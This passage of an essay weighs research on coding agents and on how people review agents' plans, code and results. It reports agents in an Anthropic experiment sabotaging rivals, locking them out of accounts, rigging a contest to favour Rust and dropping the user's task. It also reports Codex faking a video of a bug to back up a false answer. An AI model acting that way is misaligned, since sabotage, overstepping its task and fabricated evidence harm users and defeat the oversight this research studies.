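How much the agents depend on each other's work may matter too. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, compare notes on a forum and decide for themselves where to look. Agents running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while separate agents with assigned areas found 21 using about a quarter as much text. Roughly half of the 266 were outside the areas the separate agents had been told to search, and inside those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. The agents on the forum had no central plan, but an agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil anyone else's work. When agents build a game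 or a browser, one poor decision can affect everything other agents build on it.

A mechanical check also covers only what it measures. The first Fermat proof was correct, but nobody had made brevity part of the goal, and it ran to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Anthropic says the proof isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. The extra length doesn't affect the proof's validity, but it would matter to anyone who had to maintain the code.

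Lean can't check whether a statement means what people intended. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the same statement that appears in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check this way, because its statement includes definitions of 26 exceptional groups and many infinite families. If one of those definitions is wrong, the agents could produce a valid proof of a slightly different theorem, so someone who knows the subject has to read them.

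In Tau Ceti, a library of mathematics that AI systems are building in Lean, people audit the roadmaps that determine the library's contents and write the rules for reviewers, while AI systems do all the code review.

### When agents choose what to build

Some people have also let agents choose the goals. Alien Brain Trust, a one-person firm that makes courses about AI, ran a system called Paperclip for a few months, with agents as its chief executive, technology chief and finance chief. They could write code, draft content and decide what to work on next. In the firm's *Why We Killed Paperclip*, the owner recalls waking up to many notifications about work that the agents had judged reasonable but that wasn't what the firm needed that week. By the time the owner noticed the drift, the firm had a week of work to undo. Reviewing the agents' work took longer than doing it would have, so the owner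 shut the system down.

Cost was another reason for the decision, and the owner gives no figures for how much of the work was useful. The account comes from one small firm, and a company with more staff might have steered the agents better.

Anthropic's experiments are better documented, though artificial. In one, researchers asked a group of agents to work together while each created something impressive. More than half chose to build a ray tracer, which draws realistic scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code, both projects that programmers have long used to show off their skill. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. It would be unfair to blame the agents for ignoring users, since the request didn't mention any. Still, a company that asked several copies of a model to choose its next product might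 get the same idea several times.

In another experiment, three copies of a model each had to translate the same Python program into a different language, without knowing about the others. All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. Some agents repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and others locked them out of their accounts. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, but 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

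Even after a truce, the agents could still decide something that people should have decided. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers gave up the task their user had set them. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The contest also didn't measure which languages a company's programmers can maintain, which the company would want to know before choosing one.

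## What late discovery of a wrong plan costs

Suppose Rust wins the agents' contest, but the company's programmers know only Go. Somebody has to notice this and have the program translated again. Software engineers have long believed that such a correction costs far more the later it comes, which is one of the main arguments for reviewing plans. The evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests, and nearly all of it predates coding agents.

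### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

The software engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that errors take more effort to fix the later they are found. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* plotted figures from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. In one widely copied chart, an error in the requirements takes about 40 times as much effort to fix in acceptance testing, when future users try the software, as it does while the team is still writing the requirements. Another chart shows the effort rising about 100 times before delivery for large projects, though it rose less steeply in Boehm's data for small projects.

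The usual explanation is that an early mistake spreads, as the wrong refund date did. In a large system, one sentence in the requirements can affect hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of instructions for users.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of the delayed issue effect to Boehm's book or related works. The original studies did not publish their data points, and two do not make clear whether "cost" meant effort or money. A 2004 report on NASA projects cited nine sets of figures as studies of the effect. Only the set from Boehm's book came from real projects, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

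Some other evidence supports the claim. The same NASA report found that the cost of fixing errors rose steeply in five projects. Engineers from IBM and Toshiba described errors in large projects that cost more than 100 times as much to fix after delivery, though they gave no data. But NASA's Johnson Space Center found that some less critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

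### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, online shops and medical devices. The developers had timed their work as they did it and recorded the phases in which each defect entered the project and was removed. To estimate how much time a defect took, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects the developers fixed during it.

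Requirements errors took a median of 13 minutes to resolve in a requirements review, 10 in unit tests of separate parts, 33 in integration tests of the combined parts, and 24 in tests of the whole system. Design errors took a median of 11 minutes in a design review and 14 in acceptance testing. The only statistically significant rise was for errors made in planning, from 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 in unit tests.

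Medians don't show how long the slowest cases take. Among requirements errors, the slowest tenth took at least 42 minutes each in review and at least 126 in system testing, which is still only a threefold rise.

This is good evidence against a universal law, but the projects had favourable conditions. The typical team had six people and finished in about two months. All the teams followed the Team Software Process, a method built around careful early review, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. The teams removed 44% of their defects before they began coding. If they had caught the worst requirements errors by then, the ones left for system testing would have been unusually easy to fix. The records also stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues accept that the old effect may still hold for a system's basic architecture.

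A defect log is also a poor measure of the work wasted on a wrong direction. The developers logged changes that made the product correct, but a feature that nobody needed may already be correct, in which case the weeks spent on it don't appear in the log.

### What cheap code changes

Coding agents have made many corrections cheaper still. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents repaired defective pull requests using an automatic checker. The average cost per change, including the checker, ranged from $0.17 for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 to $1.73 for its Fable 5.1, less than a programmer earns in a few minutes. Sonnet repaired 90% of its cases, counting only repairs that compiled. However, the checker identified the defects for the agents, whereas a team with a mistaken plan has to find the mistake itself.

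When code takes little effort to produce, teams can also catch a wrong plan by building rough versions of it. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that agents make it practical to build several versions of something before choosing one, so a lot of deleted code doesn't necessarily mean waste. If the shop had shown two rough refund pages to its customer service staff, somebody might have spotted the wrong date. Deleting those pages afterwards would not count as rework, because building them would have helped the shop check its plan.

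Most everyday failures are easy to reverse. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which the agent went against what the developer wanted. In 90.5% of these episodes, the developer lost effort and trust, but the project was not materially changed. When the agent did cause damage, about three quarters of the cases involved code or the task in progress, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes fell into the most severe category, but nearly half of those did harm outside the project, where recovery is harder. The figures cover only failures visible in the sessions, so they probably miss flawed plans that everyone involved thought were fine.

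An agent could correct the shop's refund calculation in minutes, but other problems would remain. If the shop had stored only the order dates, it would need the delivery dates from the courier to work out the right deadlines for past orders, and the courier might no longer have them. It would also have to find the customers it had wrongly turned away. Other companies' software might read the deadline through the shop's public interface, and the shop couldn't rewrite that software itself. Customers used to counting from the order date would keep doing so until somebody persuaded them otherwise.

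Rewriting the code also doesn't recover the time spent on the wrong plan. Lillich lost a day to the unnecessary Greenhouse task. A company that spends six months attracting users to the wrong product may be able to build the right one in a week, but a competitor may already have those users.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal software training who used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The operator delegated the coding and much of the review, but kept live data out of the agents' reach and approved every release. Several of the platform's backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An agent can easily rewrite such a monitor at any time, but if the operator discovers the problem only after losing records, the new monitor won't recover them.

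### Security flaws with and without plan mode

Mistakes in security design can do lasting harm when found late, because a company can't undo the exposure of documents that strangers have already read. Datadog's *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026) examined whether plan mode prevents such mistakes. The tester asked Anthropic's Sonnet 5, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to build a small document portal where users could log in, upload files, search documents and comment on them. Each model built the portal once in plan mode and once in its default mode, which starts work immediately.

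In all six portals, any logged-in user could open and download everyone else's documents. The request hadn't said who should be able to see them. In plan mode, the agents asked about topics like programming frameworks and hosting, but never about access to documents. Datadog treats the open access as a critical flaw. It would be one if people uploaded their payslips, but it might be right for a team's shared library. The agents made this decision about the project's direction without raising it, even in plan mode.

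The other results were mixed. Composer's planned version was less secure than its unplanned one. If the owner forgot to set a secret key, the program used a default that was visible in the code, and an attacker could use that key to pose as an administrator. With GPT-5.5, planning avoided a fault that could expose working password-reset codes, but the planned version had subtler flaws. Sonnet's plan included a separate step for strengthening security, and the resulting portal had more protections, but its download button didn't work.

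Datadog found "no meaningful correlation" between plan mode and secure code, but with one run for each combination, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The tester also accepted the recommended option whenever an agent offered a choice, so the experiment tested plan mode without a critical reviewer. Because every run used the same prompt, the experiment can't show that the prompt mattered more than the mode, as Datadog concludes. Datadog sells security software and used its own scanner, although the finding about document access came from a separate review by Claude.

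### How often people rework agents' code

*Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects and found that agents' code did not change sooner than human code in the same projects. If agents' plans were often wrong in ways that people noticed, one might expect people to change agents' code sooner. The study tested a worry about "disposable" code that arose from a report by GitClear, a company that sells analysis of programmers' work. GitClear examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that, as AI assistants spread, programmers revised or reverted a growing share of lines within two weeks of writing them.

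The reasons for the changes may differ, though. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked 182 projects for about a year and also found no significant difference in how soon lines changed. But bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines within 180 days, compared with 2.7% of human lines. Agents' lines were corrected (through bug fixes, security fixes or reverts) at a 49% higher rate. Agents' code also needed relatively more maintenance in projects that merged more work without review, with the burden about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests. That is a correlation, and all the project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

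Reverts, in which a team undoes a change completely, are a closer measure of work that should not have been done. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts in the 90 days after each merge. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin, an agent that works with little supervision. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the rate for people. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages attached to changes, which misses cases where somebody rewrote the work without saying so. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted individual commits and found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's and 1.6% of people's.

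Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the lines from *Will It Survive?* in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervised, mostly Copilot, almost never appeared to change sooner than human code. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner when they treated every line as independent, but only 3 did when they accounted for how one edit often changes many lines in the same project. Rahman and colleagues also found that Xia and Miller's result about corrections depends on how one classifies the reason for each change.

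On this evidence, agents' merged code doesn't generally need replacing sooner, though it may need somewhat more bug fixing. These figures don't measure how often the plans were wrong. The refund calculation might stay untouched for years because nobody noticed the mistake, and it would then count as durable code, as would a feature that nobody uses. The figures also exclude work that a team abandons before merging.

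### Lost understanding

To correct a wrong plan, somebody has to understand what the agent built from it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested what people understand after an agent has written their code in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026). They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the program themselves.

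The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered questions about their own code without looking at it. When shown two pieces of code that did the same thing, the agent group recognised their own 59% of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 96% for the chatbot group. The agent group was also worse at explaining what a piece of code was for (63%, compared with 86%), but about as good at predicting how a change to the code would affect the game (74%, compared with 75%).

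Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The group that had started with the agent lost most of its advantage, scoring only about 4 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.71). In the researchers' statistical model, the agent group gained about 18 points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. This breakdown is less certain than the test scores because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but not how well people understood their code. The sample was also small, so a sizeable difference in either direction remains possible.

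The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model, and most developers would also have an agent for the second task. A developer who only wants a reset button can ask the agent for one without understanding the program. Understanding probably matters more when a team learns its plan was wrong and has to decide which parts to keep. The students didn't use plan mode, and Balepur and colleagues leave open whether it would help.

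A survey commissioned by the software company Undo supports the same conclusion. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that agents have sped up the writing of code and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo sells debugging tools, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

### When review pays for itself

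The earlier rule about skimming combined the chance that a plan is wrong with the chance that a reader notices. To separate them, let *p* now be the chance that a plan contains an error of direction and *d* the chance that a review catches such an error. Let *E* be the cost of correcting it before the work begins, *L* the cost of correcting it late, and *r* the cost of the review. Without review, the average cost of these errors is *p* × *L* per plan. With review, the team always pays *r*, then pays *E* for the errors it catches and *L* for those it misses:

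*r* + *p* × [*d* × *E* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

Review is cheaper on average when:

*p* × *d* × (*L* − *E*) > *r*

For *r*, take 8.2 minutes, the average time that Felder and colleagues recorded for reviewing and revising a plan in ordinary plan mode. The other two values here are invented. Suppose that a review catches half of all errors of direction and that catching one early saves four hours, or 240 minutes. The break-even value of *p* is then:

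8.2 / (0.5 × 240) ≈ 0.07

Review would pay if more than about 7% of plans had an error of direction. The threshold moves a long way when the invented values change:

| Chance that review catches the error (*d*) | Early correction saves 30 minutes | Saves 4 hours | Saves 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | never pays | 34% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 4% | 0.4% |

For a small prototype, even an excellent reviewer saves time only if nearly a third of plans are wrong. For a change that would take a week to undo, a mediocre reviewer saves time if one plan in 30 is wrong. But if the reviewer has no way of knowing about the problem, as with the network restriction recorded in another team's wiki, *d* is zero and review can't save time, however thorough it is.

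A slower review has to catch more errors to justify the extra time. Participants in the same study spent an average of 18.0 minutes when they used WAYPOINT, the researchers' own planning tool, which was 9.8 minutes longer. If 20% of plans were wrong and early correction saved four hours, WAYPOINT would save time overall only if it raised *d* by at least 0.2, for example from 0.5 to 0.7. The study didn't measure whether it did. Gorman (2026) argues in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* that finding more defects early reduces total effort only up to a point, after which the search takes more effort than it saves. Gorman, who trains programmers, suspects that the best balance for coding agents still includes a person, but offers no measurements.

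The rule also leaves out the harm that review can do. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who edited an assistant's plans often made good plans worse. If a reviewer damages 5% of sound plans and each mistake wastes an hour, the 7% threshold rises to about 9%.

Finally, *L* − *E* has to be an average, and a few very large values can dominate an average. Suppose a team finds 100 errors of direction late. Late discovery adds half an hour of work for 99 of them and 400 hours for the other, which exposes customers' documents. The median is half an hour, and a team that used it would review plans only if more than 55% of them were wrong. The average is about four and a half hours, which lowers the threshold to 6%. Medians like those from the 171 projects therefore aren't enough to determine whether review is worthwhile, even if they describe the typical error perfectly.

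## Designing plans so that people can review them

Whether a review saves time depends partly on how likely the reviewer is to catch a serious error, which can depend on how the agent writes its plan. An ordinary plan mixes facts about the code, guesses and choices in the same instructions. Felder and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich designed WAYPOINT to separate them, after practitioners described how often they skimmed plans. WAYPOINT, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, gives an existing agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, extra instructions for researching and writing a plan. It then shows the plan in a window where the developer can respond to each part.

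### What a reviewable plan contains

A WAYPOINT plan opens with the expected result and a list of what the work will leave out. A plan for the Trash in Karakeep, a bookmark manager, might exclude a separate Trash for each list. Listing exclusions makes it easy for readers to object to them, since readers seldom notice what is missing from a long document.

The agent then lists the code, documents and outside systems it inspected, and the ones it couldn't reach. If the agent that overlooked the network restriction had written that it couldn't open other teams' wikis, the reviewer might have known to check them.

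The agent must then list its assumptions and give the basis for each one, which can be something it saw in the code, a statement from a named outside source, a check it will run later, or nothing. If the code doesn't support an assumption, the agent must link it to a later check or explain what happens if the assumption is false.

For each important decision, WAYPOINT has the agent describe its choice, its reasons and the alternatives it rejected. Claude Code's plan mode has the agent give only the recommended approach, so readers may not realise there was a choice. WAYPOINT also has the agent flag decisions that affect security or depart from the request or the existing code. The agent still chooses which alternatives to list, so a better option it never thought of will be missing from WAYPOINT's plans too.

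Each phase ends with yes-or-no checks. For most of them, the agent names a command to run and the result it expects. Some checks, such as whether a page looks right, can't be reliably automated, so only a person may mark them as complete.

Before finishing the plan, the agent rereads it twice, once to find unstated assumptions and once to collapse details that only the builder needs. The developer can then comment on any passage, edit it, add a check or reject an assumption. Assumptions stand unless the developer rejects them, because Felder and colleagues worried that asking developers to confirm each one would lead to more automatic clicking. The drawback is that an assumption the developer considered and accepted looks the same in the record as one they never read.

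### One assumption, written badly and then well

The mistake in the online shop's refund plan could have appeared as a plain instruction:

> Show the refund button for 30 days after the order date.

An agent that followed WAYPOINT's format might have written this:

> This plan assumes that the 30-day refund period starts on the order date. I have no basis for this assumption. The database stores order dates, but nothing in the code states the refund policy, and I could not open the customer service handbook. If the assumption is false, customers will lose the days their parcel spends in transit, and the shop will need to store delivery dates. Only a person can check this, so someone in customer service should confirm the start date before work begins.

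A reader who knows the policy can see "30 days" in the first version and move on without considering the start date. The second version presents the start date as a separate point and tells the reader who could settle it, but it is several times as long. If the agent wrote up every assumption this way, few people would finish the plan, so it has to choose the ones that would do real damage if wrong.

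The format has two weaknesses. The agent can list only the assumptions it recognises, so it could still have missed the false one behind the Greenhouse task. The basis it gives for an assumption can also mislead reviewers. Suppose a file in the shop's code counts a 30-day warranty registration period from the order date. The agent could cite that file as evidence for the refund rule, and a reviewer who opened it would find what the agent described, even though the file only shows how warranties work.

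### Sixteen developers, two features

Felder and colleagues compared WAYPOINT with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Each of the 16 developers planned one feature with WAYPOINT and another with an ordinary plan mode, and the researchers varied the order. One feature was the Trash, and the other let users arrange the bookmarks in a list by hand and pin some to the top. None of the developers had seen Karakeep's code before. They worked on each plan until they thought an agent could build the feature from it, and agents then built the features without help.

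| | Ordinary plan mode | WAYPOINT |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise a plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about the plan's layout or wording | 12 | 7 |
| Requests about how the agent was working | 8 | 2 |
| Commitments followed in the code | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time for an agent to build the feature | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
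| Average cost of building it | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Fourteen of the 16 developers took longer with WAYPOINT, and the times include the agent's own revisions. The developers sent the plan back 21 times under each arrangement, but with WAYPOINT they asked for more each time, and more of what they asked for concerned the software. The layout probably prompted some of these requests, since a checklist at the end of every phase reminds people to ask for tests. Asking for a test doesn't mean the reviewer has found an error, and nobody had planted mistakes in the plans, so the study can't show whether reviewers caught more of them with WAYPOINT. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer made no requests.

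After each session, the developers answered three questions from memory, two about the codebase and one about how their plan met a requirement. Neither their scores nor their ratings of the plan's correctness differed significantly between the two arrangements. However, they were more willing to let the agent carry out a WAYPOINT plan without further changes, at 3.88 on a five-point scale compared with 3.38. Fifteen of the 16 said that WAYPOINT gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do.

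With three questions and 16 people, the quiz could easily have missed a modest gain. Felder and colleagues also argue that people can judge a plan's scope, assumptions and evidence without understanding the whole codebase, which seems right. But the results would be the same if a tidy layout only made plans look more trustworthy. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give developers both sound and flawed plans and see whether WAYPOINT made them readier to approve only the sound ones. The rise in readiness is also fairly weak evidence (*p* = 0.035), because the researchers tested many questionnaire items separately.

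### From the approved plan to the code

Felder and colleagues then traced the developers' own requests from the approved plans into the finished code. Agents followed 94% of these requests with WAYPOINT and 61% with ordinary plan modes. Of the seven requests that agents failed to follow in ordinary plan modes, six were about tests, a final check or delivering the work in stages. One developer, for example, had the agent copy the ticket into the plan so that it could check the result against every requirement at the end. The approved plan included this check, but the agent never did it.

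None of the seven concerned what the software should do. WAYPOINT also tells the agent to run each check and attach the evidence while it builds. These extra instructions may explain more of the gap than the developers' reviews do. The researchers present the counts as descriptive because the two sets of commitments differed in size and content.

The seventh was the data-access layer, the shared module for Karakeep's bookmarks. An agent built it as planned but used it in only one place. It was easy to confirm that the layer existed, but the developer wanted the rest of the program to use it. A simple text search could have checked that no other file reads bookmarks directly, and that check would have failed at once.

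WAYPOINT's more detailed plans didn't prevent such departures entirely. One agent wrote the server code for a requested restore feature but left out the interface. Another agent set a list's order after the page had loaded, which its plan had explicitly ruled out.

The 16 WAYPOINT plans contained 210 checks. Agents marked 161 as complete and attached evidence. The other 49, about three per plan, stayed open because they needed a person. The evidence is the agents' own account of their work, and no developer in the study read it.

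### What the tests missed

All 32 implementations that agents wrote from a plan passed the tests of the ticket's requirements, as did the 16 written without one. The tests did not cover the interface, the search system's workers or other background tasks, so the version missing its planned web and mobile changes passed. That version failed type checking, a routine check that the parts of a program exchange the right kinds of data. The version with the neglected data-access layer also passed the tests, because it behaved correctly.

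Other measures did differ. Type checking succeeded for 15 of the 16 WAYPOINT implementations and 13 of the 16 from ordinary plan modes. Agents using WAYPOINT wrote an average of 7.6 new tests, compared with 3.3 for agents using ordinary plan modes. Two implementations from ordinary plan modes each caused an existing test to fail, and no WAYPOINT implementation did.

People often don't look for faults once a test passes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made the checks fail, but when faulty code passed, they often missed the problem and remained highly confident. Many ran only general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

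The WAYPOINT study provides even less evidence about wrong direction. Each ticket had a background section, numbered requirements, exclusions and acceptance criteria. Somebody had already decided that Karakeep should have a Trash and what it should do. The agents without plans passed the same tests, so there was evidently little for a plan to correct in the work the tests covered.

The developers also had no colleagues to consult and no history with the product. They couldn't have remembered an undocumented promise or a restriction in another team's wiki, so the list of sources that the agent couldn't reach was unlikely to help them. Felder and colleagues had good reason to choose small, clear tasks, since each developer had to review a whole plan in one session. But testing how well people direct an agent would require a request that was wrong or incomplete, and reviewers who knew enough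 to notice.

### Asking about decisions first

An agent can also ask the programmer to make design decisions before it writes any code. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that asks yes-or-no questions about the design, with arguments for each answer and links to the relevant code. The tool keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit, and writes tests for each answer.

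The paper's example is software that manages reviews of conference submissions. A plan might state that the software will hide reviewers' names from authors, which sounds complete. If Aporia instead asks whether the software should hide those names, the programmer may remember that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either.

Fourteen programmers each added one feature to this software with Aporia and another with Claude Code, using the same underlying model. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules their software enforced. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. One participant believed that people unconnected with a paper could not see any of it, but they could open the PDF. Another realised while answering questions about a Claude Code session, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

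This is better evidence of understanding than the WAYPOINT quiz, but it doesn't show that the programmers made good decisions. The tasks were deliberately open-ended, and Kasibatla and colleagues don't claim that the method suits bug fixes or other well-defined work.

Aporia also has familiar problems. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The same person added a rule to exclude reviewers who had mentored an author, although the software had no information about mentoring. Most participants paid little attention to the tests. If the agent doesn't ask about something important, the programmer has to raise it unprompted.

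### Dividing the steps between person and agent

Approval usually covers a whole plan at once, but a person may want to delegate some steps and keep others. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2024) presents a document editor for scientific research in which an agent proposes a list of steps, and the user can edit them and assign each one to the user or the agent. The agent pauses when it reaches one of the user's steps. The user can also correct a step's result, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a search, before the agent uses it in the next step.

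Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and a chatbot that used the same agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3, but their ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. In the laboratory, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as deep reading and decisions about strategy. One often kept the final step because it involved the project's main new idea, and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before.

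In a software project, a developer could similarly leave the refund page to the agent but confirm the policy themselves. Feng and colleagues studied literature research and measured people's experience, not the mistakes they caught, so it is unknown whether this would prevent errors. The chatbot they compared with Cocoa also lacked an editable plan, so the comparison can't show which of Cocoa's features made it easier to steer.

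### Making reviewers think before they accept

All these tools let a determined user approve a plan without reading it. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt this, for example by making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. It also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it, and the measures mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking.

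Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link to the relevant line of code makes a plan easier to check, but there is nothing to link to when the plan depends on a refund policy that nobody wrote down.

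*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two exercises for people reviewing AI-generated plans. The 214 participants reviewed a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw that carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to choose a step and identify what the AI had assumed. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

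The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and the group that considered failures accepted it most often. This was the only significant difference in over-reliance, so the experiment did not show that looking for assumptions works better than no measure at all. Participants rated the combination of both measures most helpful, but it didn't significantly reduce over-reliance either.

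A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to contradict the first. In it, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the group with no measure. But this analysis reversed the order of all four groups and made the flawed plans look easier to judge than the sound ones, when the raw results showed the opposite. Swapping the codes for accurate and inaccurate answers would produce this pattern. If that happened, the second analysis supports asking about assumptions. The published results don't settle whether asking about assumptions helps. They also come from writing tasks, where participants saw the finished draft along with the plan.

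Any such measure may also become less effective over time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless text to get past it, and recommends adding friction only where people rely on the AI too much. For the refund page, the developer might have to write down who confirmed the start date but could approve the file names without comment.

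## Whether to review the plan, the steps or the result

WAYPOINT and Aporia both involve a person before the agent writes any code. Programmers disagree about whether that is the best time. Some prefer to review what the agent has built, and others prefer to have it build in small steps so they can change direction along the way. They disagree partly because they expect different kinds of mistakes, and each approach catches some kinds much better than others.

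### A paragraph or two thousand lines

The argument for reviewing plans is that they are short. If an engineer keeps the approach in their head, a colleague can't review anything until the change is finished, and "by then rework is slow", according to Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*. When the agent writes a plan first, the engineer can correct a paragraph instead of a finished change.

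Dex Horthy, who founded HumanLayer, which makes tools for working with coding agents, argued in *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2025) for reviewing the plan rather than all the code. A colleague was submitting 2,000-line changes every few days, too much for Horthy to keep reading closely, but he could read a 200-line plan. He reasoned that one bad line in a plan could lead to hundreds of bad lines of code, and that a misunderstanding in the research behind the plan could lead to thousands. He stopped reading every line of code but still read the tests with some care.

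Horthy tried the method on a bug in BAML, a programming language with a codebase of 300,000 lines. Claude concluded in its first research document that there was no bug, so he discarded the document and asked for another. He then had Claude write one plan using the new research and one without research. He said both would have worked, but the researched plan fixed the problem in a better place, and the maintainers merged that version. By reading the research first, Horthy caught Claude's error about the code before the agent built anything on it.

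HumanLayer later gave up part of this advice. ZenML's *Evolving AI Coding Agent Workflows from Research-Plan-Implement to CRISPY* (2026) summarises HumanLayer's talk on what happened when thousands of engineers used the method. Plans ran to about 1,000 lines for features that needed about 1,000 lines of code, so reviewing the plan no longer cut reading tenfold. The code often departed from the plan, and reviewers had to read both. People who had spent an hour on a plan also grew attached to it. HumanLayer itself had to replace large parts of systems whose code nobody had read.

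The company now has engineers review a design document of about 200 lines. It covers the current system, the intended result, the existing patterns the agent will copy, and open questions. Engineers also check a two-page outline of the stages, skim the full plan, and read the code. In the slides for *Slop is a Skill Issue*, Dietert, an engineer at Mercury, calls good plans "nearly enough" and then repeatedly asks the audience to read the code. The original argument holds only for documents much shorter than the code they describe, and only when engineers also review the code.

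### Judging what the agent did

Critics of plan review point out that an agent writes its plan before it has run into the real difficulties. Horthy, for example, describes spending seven hours with another engineer trying to remove Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, from a software library called parquet-java. The research rested on the false assumption that they could move certain parts of the code without bringing further Hadoop dependencies along. Neither was an expert in that codebase, so reading the plan more closely probably wouldn't have helped. Trying to move one part might have exposed the problem much sooner.

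These critics want people to review the finished change along with the agent's account of what it tried, what broke and how it responded. Reviewers would then comment on real decisions instead of predictions. But the agent's account can be false. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Dan Luu recalls asking Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several impossible answers, Codex named a plausible change and produced a video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce this by hand and found that Codex had made an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

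Luu still trusts testing more than human review. The best software quality Luu has seen came from a workflow with very heavy testing and no human review, and it was well above the quality of any workflow that relied on review. Luu admits to being biased by a first decade of work at a company with unusually strong testing. The claim is plausible for faults that a test can define, but the refund page passed its tests because they contained the same wrong date as the code.

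Two kinds of mistake are hard to see in a working result. Software can run perfectly and still be something nobody should have built, a point Fowler (2026) discusses in *Fragments*. Fowler agrees that review serves more to steer a codebase than to catch bugs, and adds that it lets people share different views of the product. Poor structure is also easy to miss. For three or four months, HumanLayer let agents work with light supervision and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. AAIF's *Dex Horthy* (2026) reports that the company abandoned all of the resulting 30,000 to 40,000 lines, which included four separate processes that communicated in a needlessly complicated way. Horthy attributes this to agents imitating the code they find, so that one poor decision becomes the model for the next.

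### Building a little at a time

A third group would avoid the choice by producing a first result early. Willison's *Preferring throwaway code over design docs* recommends a process from the developer Doug Turnbull, who builds a prototype, takes detailed notes, throws the prototype away and only then builds the real feature. The advice dates from 2024, and agents have since made prototypes much easier to build, but the process still depends on people being willing to discard something that works.

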